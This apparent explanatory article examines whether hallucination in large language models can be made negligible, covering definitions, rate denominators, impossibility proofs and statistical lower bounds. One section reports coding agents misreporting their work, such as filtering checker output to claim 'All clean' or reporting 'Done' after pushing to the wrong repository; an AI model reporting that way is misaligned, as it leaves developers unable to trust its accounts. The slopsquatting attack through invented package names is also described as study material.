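# Can hallucination in large language models be made negligible, and what would that mean for using them in engineering?

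## What counts as a hallucination, and what would a negligible rate be?

A large language model is a program that generates text, including code, from patterns in a very large body of existing text. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do coding agents, which work through a programming task in many steps and use tools such as a code runner or web search. Most of what current models write is fluent, but some of it is false. Researchers call a false passage a hallucination when it reads as smoothly and confidently as a true one.

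Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inherent to large language models. Xu and colleagues (2024), Banerjee and colleagues (2024) and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, argue that it is, because any model that a computer can run must answer some questions falsely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that it results from how developers train and score models, and that better scoring would make it rarer. It is hard to judge between these views partly because neither "hallucination" nor "negligible" has a single agreed meaning.

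### How a language model produces text

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. After "The chemical symbol for gold is", nearly all the probability falls on "Au". After "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a date has to follow, and the model spreads its probability over dates even if the right one never occurred in its training text.

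In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model until it assigns high probability to the text in its training collection, which produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. Truth affects a base model only to the extent that true sentences are more common than false ones. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or an agent, using examples of good answers and rewards for outputs that people or automatic graders prefer. This can make true statements more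 likely, but it adds no step that checks a sentence against the world before the user sees it. Web search and code runners supply outside evidence, but the model still writes its answer from that evidence token by token and can misstate it.

The probabilities are still some guide to reliability. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Base models are often close to calibrated, but post-training can make them less so. Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

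Calibration becomes useful when the model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by outputting something like "I don't know". If a calibrated model abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, at least nine in ten of the answers it gives will be right, but it will also withhold some answers that would have been correct.

### The definition and its neighbours

A hallucination is a plausible but false output presented as true. Gibberish, fiction that a user asked for, and guesses clearly marked as guesses don't count. Some papers call the same thing confabulation, but others, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, keep that word for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. This narrower sense covers the three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai, but not a popular misconception that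 a model repeats every time.

Whether an output is false depends on what it is checked against, and the reference used to define hallucination has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through document summaries to factual error in general. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer is correct about the world but wrong according to the passage. Liu and colleagues therefore ask every evaluator to state what counts as the truth, what the model could see of it, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In engineering the reference is often concrete, such as a package registry, the documentation of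 the installed version, the text of a standard, or the log of commands that actually ran.

Unfaithfulness to a supplied document overlaps with hallucination but isn't the same. A summary stating that a company beat forecasts, when the article reported a miss, is both, because it makes a false claim about the article. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is unfaithful but contains nothing false. Researchers call output that contradicts the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination, and usually call output that goes beyond the text or conflicts with outside facts an extrinsic one.

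Faulty reasoning is harder to separate from hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe a web agent told to press "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent clicks a "Submit" button that isn't there, it has hallucinated the button. If it describes the form correctly but clicks "Cancel", it has planned badly. But bad reasoning can also produce a false statement. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Kalai and colleagues class this as a hallucination although the underlying error is in counting.

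Liu and colleagues would also exclude from hallucination cases in which training rewarded a confident answer despite the model's own uncertainty, which is close to the central case for Kalai and colleagues. An engineer who receives the answer cannot see which of these causes produced it, so a definition based on the output is more usable in practice.

An ordinary software bug is a defect in code whose parts all exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) offers a good test, which is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing what it refers to. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an ordinary bug, since the algorithm is real and the repair is small. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because no such module exists and the debugger would have to replace the import. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods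 for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same line, counting code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed and leaving out syntax errors. Other researchers count every coding error as a hallucination, so two published rates of "code hallucination" may measure quite different things.

### What it looks like in engineering work

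Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that does not exist in npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Sixteen went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a set of configuration options and a security tip. In another case, MiniMax-M3 attributed a nonexistent package for cleaning user input to Microsoft, which removes a reader's main reason to look it up. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone can register such a name and publish malware under it, so that a developer who runs the install command installs the malware. These prompts planted the false name, so they test whether a model corrects a mistaken user and are weak evidence of how often it invents a package unprompted.

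Models can also invent functions and parameters in libraries that do exist. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) gives an Android example in which a model had to update an outdated audio call. The model used a constant named `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which the class's documentation does not list. These errors are relatively easy to find, since a compiler or a search of the documentation exposes them.

A compiler can't catch a misquoted standard. Suppose an engineer asks for the load limit that a safety standard sets for an elevator, and the model supplies a clause number and a figure that appear nowhere in the standard. A program that uses that figure will still compile and run. Dasu and colleagues tested a similar case, using requests that involve fictional protocols and fabricated version numbers. Across their whole set, 43% of the hallucinations were false statements in the comments or accompanying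 explanation of a working program, which no compiler would flag.

Coding agents also make false reports about their own work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes subtler cases from real conversations between developers and agents. One agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line showing only that the check had run, and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Another agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

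Of 435 work reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. That figure is not quite a hallucination rate, because it includes claims that went further than the agent's records could support, and some of those may have been true.

### A rate needs a denominator

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, answers 500 correctly and 21 wrongly, and declines the other 479. The 21 errors are 2.1% of all questions, 4.0% of the 521 answers given, and 4.2% of the 500 questions it got wrong or declined. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely used test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, calculates its hallucination rate the third way. The lowest rate on the test in late 2026 is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

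The three figures are close together in this example, but they don't have to be. The table adds two older models, using results OpenAI published for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows are derived from the first three.

| | Worked example | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 50.0% | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 2.1% | 26% | 75% |
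| Declined, of all questions | 47.9% | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 4.0% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 4.2% | 33% | 99% |

The right denominator depends on the purpose. An operator who wants to know how many errors to expect from a given workload needs errors as a share of all questions. A reader who wants to know how likely a given answer is to be wrong needs them as a share of answers given. Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly measure how well a model declines when it lacks the answer, but this rate can look alarmingly high for an excellent model. A model that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and never declines, has an error rate of 1% by the first two measures and 100% by the third. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0% by this last measure. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless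 accuracy is reported with it.

The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted, such as individual claims or whole responses. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the o3 model's individual claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. Longer responses give more room for an error. For invented packages, the rate per output is lower than the rate per mention. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reports 3.6–5.0% of package mentions but 2.2–3.4% of generated outputs from the same runs.

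### Three meanings of "negligible"

In the mathematical sense, a hallucination rate can be made negligible if its probability can be pushed as close to zero as we like. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue that suitable algorithms and enough good training data can bring the probability of a hallucination below any chosen limit, such as one in a billion. Errors may remain on infinitely many possible inputs, provided that those inputs together are rare enough. The claim is about what is possible in principle, and doesn't cover how much data a given limit would take or how near today's models are to it.

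A negligible rate could mean **a rate below that of a competent human in the same job**. This standard may allow many errors in jobs where people often make them. The comparison has to cover the same tasks, the same checks and every kind of serious mistake. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that most categories of bug in AI-written code also occur in code written by hand, but that hallucination is characteristic of AI-written code. Counting only hallucinations would therefore bias the comparison in the human's favor. A model that occasionally invents a function could make either fewer or more errors overall than the programmer it replaces.

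**An expected loss small enough to accept.** Here the error rate is only one factor among several:

expected loss = number of uses × error rate × share of errors that checks miss × cost of each missed error

If a firm puts 100,000 questions a year to the model from the worked example, an error rate of 2.1% of all questions gives 2,100 errors. If the firm's checks miss 5% of them, 105 get through, and at $200 each they cost $21,000 a year. At $1 million each, they would cost $105 million. The rate's denominator has to match the uses being counted, which here are all questions. Using the 4.2% figure, which has a different denominator, would wrongly double the estimate.

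The harm a hallucination does varies greatly with the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Abstentions also create work that the formula omits, because somebody still has to answer the 47,900 questions a year that the model in this example declines.

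## Do the impossibility proofs show that hallucination cannot be removed?

The impossibility proofs show that no computer program can answer every question correctly under every possible definition of the truth, but they do not establish how often a language model has to be wrong in use. Most of the proofs rest on diagonalization, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

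### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers only a language model's inputs and outputs, not how it works inside. It treats a model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any finite string of text and returns another string after finitely many steps. It also treats the truth as a function, which assigns exactly one correct answer to every string. The developer can train the model on as many questions and correct answers as they like. A model hallucinates, in the paper's sense, if at every stage of training it answers at least one string incorrectly. This definition covers every kind of mistake, so it is much broader than "plausible but false".

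The proof constructs a truth that every model on a list gets wrong somewhere:

1. List the models. A model gets a new entry after each training example, so the list includes every stage of its training.
2. List all possible input strings.
3. Fill in a table with each model's answer to each input.
4. Go down the diagonal, and define the correct answer to each input as something other than the answer in the diagonal cell.

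The table below shows the top left corner of such a list, with numbers as answers. Each number in the row "Truth A" is one more than the bold diagonal number in the same column.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 5 | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 | **1** | 0 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | **8** |
| Truth A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
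| Truth B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Under Truth A, model 0 is wrong on input 0, model 1 on input 1, and so on down the list. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained model is already on the list and is wrong on the input that matches its own number. But the construction guarantees only one error per model, and model 0 answers the other three inputs correctly.

To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to each input differ from the answers of more models. The correct answer to input 3, for example, must differ from the answers of models 0, 1, 2 and 3. Truth B uses the smallest number that none of those models gave. Model 0 is now wrong on every input, model 1 on every input from 1 onwards, and model 2 on every input from 2 onwards. Since there are infinitely many inputs, each model makes infinitely many errors.

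The construction works for any collection of models that a program can list, such as all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It also works for any single computable model, because its training stages form such a list. Suzuki and colleagues prove the stronger result that there is a single truth on which every computable model hallucinates, although no program can compute that truth.

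Having the model check its own answers doesn't avoid the problem, because the model and the check together are another computable function. The same is true of a bigger model or a group of models that vote. But Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem no longer applies when a system can look up information about the truth that was not in its training examples. A code runner alone wouldn't qualify, since it adds computing power but no facts.

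### The halting-problem variant

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that gives its own code to the first and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. This is the same diagonal argument, with the second program in place of the constructed truth.

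In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) apply the halting problem to language models. A transformer, the type of network behind most current models, can in principle simulate any computer program, so no general method can predict whether such a model will ever stop writing. They infer that a model cannot predict its own output, so it cannot check that output beforehand and may write anything, including falsehoods.

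The last steps don't follow. A program that always prints "I don't know" is predictable, even though no method predicts all programs. Deployed models also stop at a maximum length, so anyone can find out whether they halt by running them. And software can check an answer before the user sees it.

Banerjee and colleagues argue separately that no fact-checker can catch every hallucination. Their proof counts any difference from an ideal model's answer, even a single character, as a hallucination, so a correct answer in different words would fail. They conclude that every stage of generation has a non-zero probability of error. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out a probability as small as one in a trillion.

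*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a sounder version of the proof, in which the user asks whether programs halt. A model that must answer "halts" or "runs forever" for every program will be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could correct those with a lookup table and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Whether a program halts is an ordinary fact about it, so this proof doesn't need a specially constructed truth. It does need the model to give a definite answer every time.

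### How infinitely many errors can be negligible

Suzuki and colleagues measure the probability that a model errs on an input drawn at random from those it receives in use.

Suppose that users send input 1 half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, input 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model answers the first 30 inputs correctly and all later ones incorrectly. It is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but the chance that a user sends one of them is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. If the model also answered the next ten inputs correctly, that chance would fall to about one in a trillion, though the model would still be wrong on infinitely many inputs.

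*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) overlooks this when it concludes from errors on infinitely many inputs that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The number of inputs on which a model fails doesn't determine how often those inputs occur.

The theorem of Suzuki and colleagues holds under these conditions:

- Every input has at least one acceptable answer. If a question has no yes-or-no answer, a statement to that effect can be the acceptable one.
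- The training inputs are independent random draws from the same distribution as the inputs in use.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. The authors add that the result essentially survives if only the most frequent answer to each input is acceptable.
- There is enough training data.
- To know in advance how much is enough, the developer also needs a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs up to each length, and this minimum has to approach 100% as the length grows. Without such a guarantee some finite amount of data still suffices, but nobody can say beforehand how much.

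The theorem assumes nothing about the truth, which may follow no pattern and may even be impossible to compute. Under these conditions, a developer can set any limits above zero on the hallucination probability and on the risk of drawing an unlucky training set, and some training method will meet both.

### How much data the proof needs

The proof uses rote memorization. The program stores every training question with its answer, returns the stored answer when that question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. There are finitely many strings up to any given length, so with enough random examples the program will have seen nearly all the short questions users are likely to ask. The guarantee about lengths ensures that longer questions are rare.

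The number of training examples that suffices for this method is

m = (K / q) × ln(K / 2q), with K = A^(n+1)

Here A is the number of symbols in the alphabet, n is a cutoff length, and q is the largest possible share of inputs that are longer than n. The cutoff must be long enough that q is less than half of each of the developer's two limits.

Suppose that questions are written with 26 letters and a space, and that at most 0.4% of them are longer than 20 characters, about the length of "What is a compiler?". Under the formula, bringing the hallucination probability below 1%, with at most a 1% risk of an unlucky training set, requires about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. Current models train on trillions of tokens, more than 20 orders of magnitude fewer. Each additional character in the cutoff multiplies the requirement by at least 27.

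Suzuki and colleagues prove that if nothing is known beforehand about the correct answers, the data requirement grows exponentially for every training method. With too few examples, any method has an expected hallucination probability of at least one half for some set of correct answers and some distribution of inputs. If the correct answers follow no pattern, those in the training data give no information about the rest.

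The theorem is therefore an existence result and doesn't guarantee anything in practice. According to the paper, real models should not need this much data, because real language has regularities that a model can learn and that the proof deliberately ignores. The theorem does refute the claim that computability alone keeps the hallucination rate above some fixed level.

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the inputs a model meets in use match its training data. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that a model in an open-ended world will always meet cases its training data did not represent, and must then generalize with no guarantee of being right. In engineering, this happens whenever a library has a new release after the model was trained. An attacker who searches for inputs that make a model fail also creates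 a mismatch between training and use. Xu's argument is a good reason to doubt any permanent guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong.

### Does the real world contradict the model?

Xu and colleagues apply their result to real models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This is the weakest step in their argument. The proof starts with the models and then defines a truth that contradicts them, but facts such as the melting point of copper or the arguments a library function accepts don't depend on what a model answers.

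The argument also applies to pocket calculators and flight-control programs. Both are computable functions, so for each there is some constructed truth that it gets wrong infinitely often. Engineers still rely on both, because the constructed truths are not the ones that matter for those devices.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues also prove that if the truth belongs to a collection of computable functions that a program can list, some model can learn it from finitely many examples and make no errors afterwards. Suzuki and colleagues don't rely on this result because nobody can guarantee that the real truth belongs to such a collection.

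The paper's experiments don't show that hallucination cannot be removed either. In tests run between December 2023 and May 2024, GPT-4 Turbo correctly listed all 64 six-letter strings made of *a* and *b*, but failed on the 128 seven-letter strings. Xu and colleagues present this as support for their theory, since the length of the list doubles with each added letter. But a few lines of code could print all 128 strings with trivial computation, so the failure shows that the model was unreliable at a task well within the limits of computability.

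Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models must not make safety-critical decisions without external aids or human control, and Cossio repeats this as a consequence of the theorems. This may well be good advice, but supporting it requires knowing how often models fail at such decisions and how much harm the failures do, and the theorems establish neither.

### What changes if the model may say "I don't know"

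The diagonal construction works only if any answer can be marked wrong. It fails if "I don't know" is always acceptable, because a model that gives this answer to every question never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about their own argument, which is statistical. Bowen Xu objects to the original proof partly because it counts an admission of ignorance as a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues reply that a model that never answers is useless, and that if it answers even one question outside its training data, they can construct a ground truth that makes the answer wrong. This is correct, but as before, the constructed truth need not be the real one.

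Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines what remains of the impossibility when a system may abstain. The axioms of ordinary arithmetic prove some statements, refute others and leave the rest open. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, whatever it does with the open ones. A system that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some questions that have a settled answer.

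If a model can abstain, the proofs no longer show that it must make errors, only that it must leave some questions unanswered. Imamura points out that this is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate. The limit also doesn't apply to every subject. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program exists that correctly determines whether any statement is true. Xu and colleagues still class this theory as prone to hallucination, because the time needed to check a statement grows extremely fast with its length. But a system that runs out of time can abstain. Whether developers can train language models to abstain at the right moments is a separate, empirical question.

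### Undecidable questions in program analysis

Software engineers face undecidable questions whenever they review or refactor code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. Such properties include whether the program can misuse memory, whether it can reach a given line, and whether it behaves identically to another version.

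Undecidable in general doesn't mean hard in each case. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools and asked whether each program terminates on all inputs. The competition's scoring makes guessing expensive:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program terminates | +2 |
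| Correctly says that it can run forever, with a valid proof | +1 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly says that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says that it terminates | −32 |

Each model answered ten times per program, and any disagreement among the answers was recorded as "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only the competition's winning tool. Abstaining mattered most for the weaker models. Qwen3-32B scored 225 points with single answers and 2,895 with this method. GPT-5's answers disagreed on only 3% of the programs.

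Both leading models are now more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But the test is easier than the general problem because it leaves out programs whose answers nobody has been able to work out. The models were also much worse at proving their answers than at giving them. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, its proof passed an automatic check only 41% of the time. An engineer who needs a guarantee would have to treat the other correct answers as unproven.

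The computability proofs show only that a system that must always answer cannot have an error rate of exactly zero over all possible questions. None of the three meanings of "negligible" requires a rate of zero. A lower bound on the error rate of real models would have to come from the statistics of their training, and Kalai and colleagues derive such bounds for base models.

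## Why do models invent facts even when their training data are accurate?

A base model invents facts because it is trained to predict text accurately, which requires assigning some probability to true statements it has never seen. When the model generates text, that probability leads it to produce specific claims, most of them false. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this reasoning to derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate, and later papers extended it to prompts, limited memory and badly calibrated models. All these bounds rest on assumptions, several of which fail in engineering work.

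### Facts that appear only once

The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no rule, so a model can learn them only if its training data contain them. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" makes a good prediction, but a program that makes up whole sentences like this one will almost always write something false. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, from other examples.

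In this setting, every training document is accurate and contains at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and no user asks a misleading question. These conditions favor the model, and the only remaining problem is that the training data are incomplete.

Kalai and Vempala measure this incompleteness with the Good–Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of observations that occur exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If observations arrive in random order, the last one is new only if it occurs nowhere else. The share of observations that occur exactly once therefore estimates how likely the next one is to be new.

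Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. The estimate then gives a 20% chance that the next mention will contain a birthday the model has not seen. A calibrated model therefore puts about 20% of its probability on unseen birthdays. Since it can only guess those dates, it gets about one in 365 right, and about 19.9% of all the birthday statements it generates are false.

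The once-seen rate is calculated by dividing by the number of mentions, not the number of people. If the text covered 10,000 people, 2,000 of them once and the other 8,000 five times each, there would be 42,000 mentions and the rate would be only 4.8%.

For at least 99% of training sets, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

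where n is the number of training documents. To find the miscalibration, sort all statements into groups to which the model gives similar probabilities, and work out how often the statements in each group occur on average in the source of the training text. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move for the model to match those averages.

The last two terms are safety margins. For the sandwich sentences they are tiny, because false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber true ones. Birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone is 0.82 and the inequality guarantees nothing. The 20% is still a sensible estimate, but proving it requires the later theorem described below.

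More training data does not necessarily lower the once-seen rate. Developers remove duplicates from their training text, and in many collections the share of items that occur only once stays constant as the collection grows. The bound also applies separately to each type of fact, so a model may almost never get a famous person's birthday wrong and still invent most of the details in the minutes of a town meeting.

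Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be made much stronger in general. A program could memorize its training facts and assign everything else a total probability equal to the once-seen rate, spread evenly. It would be nearly calibrated and would hallucinate no more often than that rate.

Despite its title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Its lower bound on the hallucination rate applies to calibrated models, and post-training reduces hallucination partly by making models less calibrated. The bound also assumes that the model has no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another.

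### From judging statements to generating them

The 2025 theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers prompts, answers of "I don't know", and every kind of error. It compares generating a valid answer with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model whose probabilities don't separate valid answers from errors will generate errors.

The judging task is a test in which half the examples are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test. It accepts an example if it gives that example a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then gives

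err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the share of the model's outputs that are errors.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test examples that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of possible errors. With prompts, it is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.
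- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the examples that the model accepts, and compare the total probability the model gives them with their total share of the training distribution. The difference is δ.

Suppose each prompt asks for one person's birthday and has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The model knows the answer to 80% of the prompts. For the other 20%, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, and it never answers "I don't know" because that answer never appears in the training data. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the right one. Valid answers make up half the test, so the model misclassifies half of the test answers for these prompts, and err_iiv is 10%. Since δ is zero here, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 2/364, or 19.5%.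 The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The proof considers two kinds of mistake. If the model accepts an error, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|. If a calibrated model rejects valid examples that make up 20% of the training distribution, it also puts about 20% of its own probability on outputs below that threshold. Valid outputs account for very little of this, at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid examples and errors each make up half of the test.

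For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a version based on the once-seen rate. With 99% probability,

err ≥ once-seen rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples the third term is 0.90, so there is still no guarantee. With 100 million examples and a once-seen rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong. The paper also gives an efficient method that is perfectly calibrated and, with these numbers, gets at most 20.1% wrong, so the bound is close to the best possible.

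This result depends on the model being calibrated, and ordinary pretraining produces calibration. The training penalty is larger when the model gave less probability to the text that actually came next. If the model's total probability for the examples it accepts were too low or too high, multiplying all those probabilities by the same factor would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, which measures this miscalibration, equals the slope of the penalty as that factor changes, so δ is close to zero when training reaches a minimum.

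A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would put all its probability on a response that never occurs in the birthday data, so its calibration error, δ, would be 1 and the bound would no longer constrain its error rate. Post-training can move a model toward answering "I don't know", unless its developers reward guessing.

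The inequality also covers errors about things that follow a rule, if the model is too weak to represent the rule. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both openings are equally common, its error rate is at least one half. A better model can avoid such errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer.

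### Is giving up calibration enough?

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often facts repeat in the training data. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the once-seen rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate below the once-seen rate is consistent with the bound.

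They then deliberately miscalibrated models. While fine-tuning the language model T5-Small on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last part of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The model had become overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it generated uncertain ones less often.

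The method worked less well on two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them late increased it. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may output the repeated facts where they don't belong.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that miscalibration alone is not an escape. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. Their main bound is

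hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (r × |U|))

Here K is the largest possible number of true statements, |U| is the number of statements the model has not seen, and r is the accepted risk that the bound fails. Suppose there are a million unseen statements for every true one, and r is 1%. Then at least 99.99% of the model's output that is not in its training data is false. A model with an innovation rate of 20% therefore hallucinates at least 19.998% of the time, regardless of its calibration.

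A second argument in the paper explains why changing how the model distributes its guesses doesn't help. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false. If it concentrates on a few, nothing makes those few more likely to be true, so they are almost certainly false as well. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond its training data. Miscalibration helps only when it makes the model go beyond that data less often.

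The result depends heavily on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, a model cannot learn that 17 + 38 = 55 is a better guess than 17 + 38 = 56 if it has seen neither. The framework also defines a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training text might produce, so a correct sum that the source would never produce counts as a hallucination.

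Das and Srivastava tried to relax this in an experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the share that failed closely followed the share of new text. But these models are so weak that most new text they produce is probably garbled. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a model that has learned grammar, arithmetic or a programming language.

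*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that under the original assumptions, no learner could discover a new truth except by extraordinary luck. But AI models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow break down. The equal-likelihood assumption is therefore false for mathematics, and probably for any field with learnable structure.

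Their replacement is a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. If the frontier statements that a model generates have a probability γ of being true, it can expect

discoveries / hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 50% the model makes one discovery for each hallucination, and at γ = 90% it makes nine. A model that makes only safe guesses has a better ratio but makes fewer surprising discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that the models made more correct discoveries when more of the facts in their training sets appeared only once. Filtering rare facts out of the training data could therefore reduce both hallucination and usefulness.

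### Facts the model has seen but cannot store

The once-seen explanation does not easily account for invented references to papers and books. Kalai and Vempala note that most references appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in publication indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models have invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one reason.

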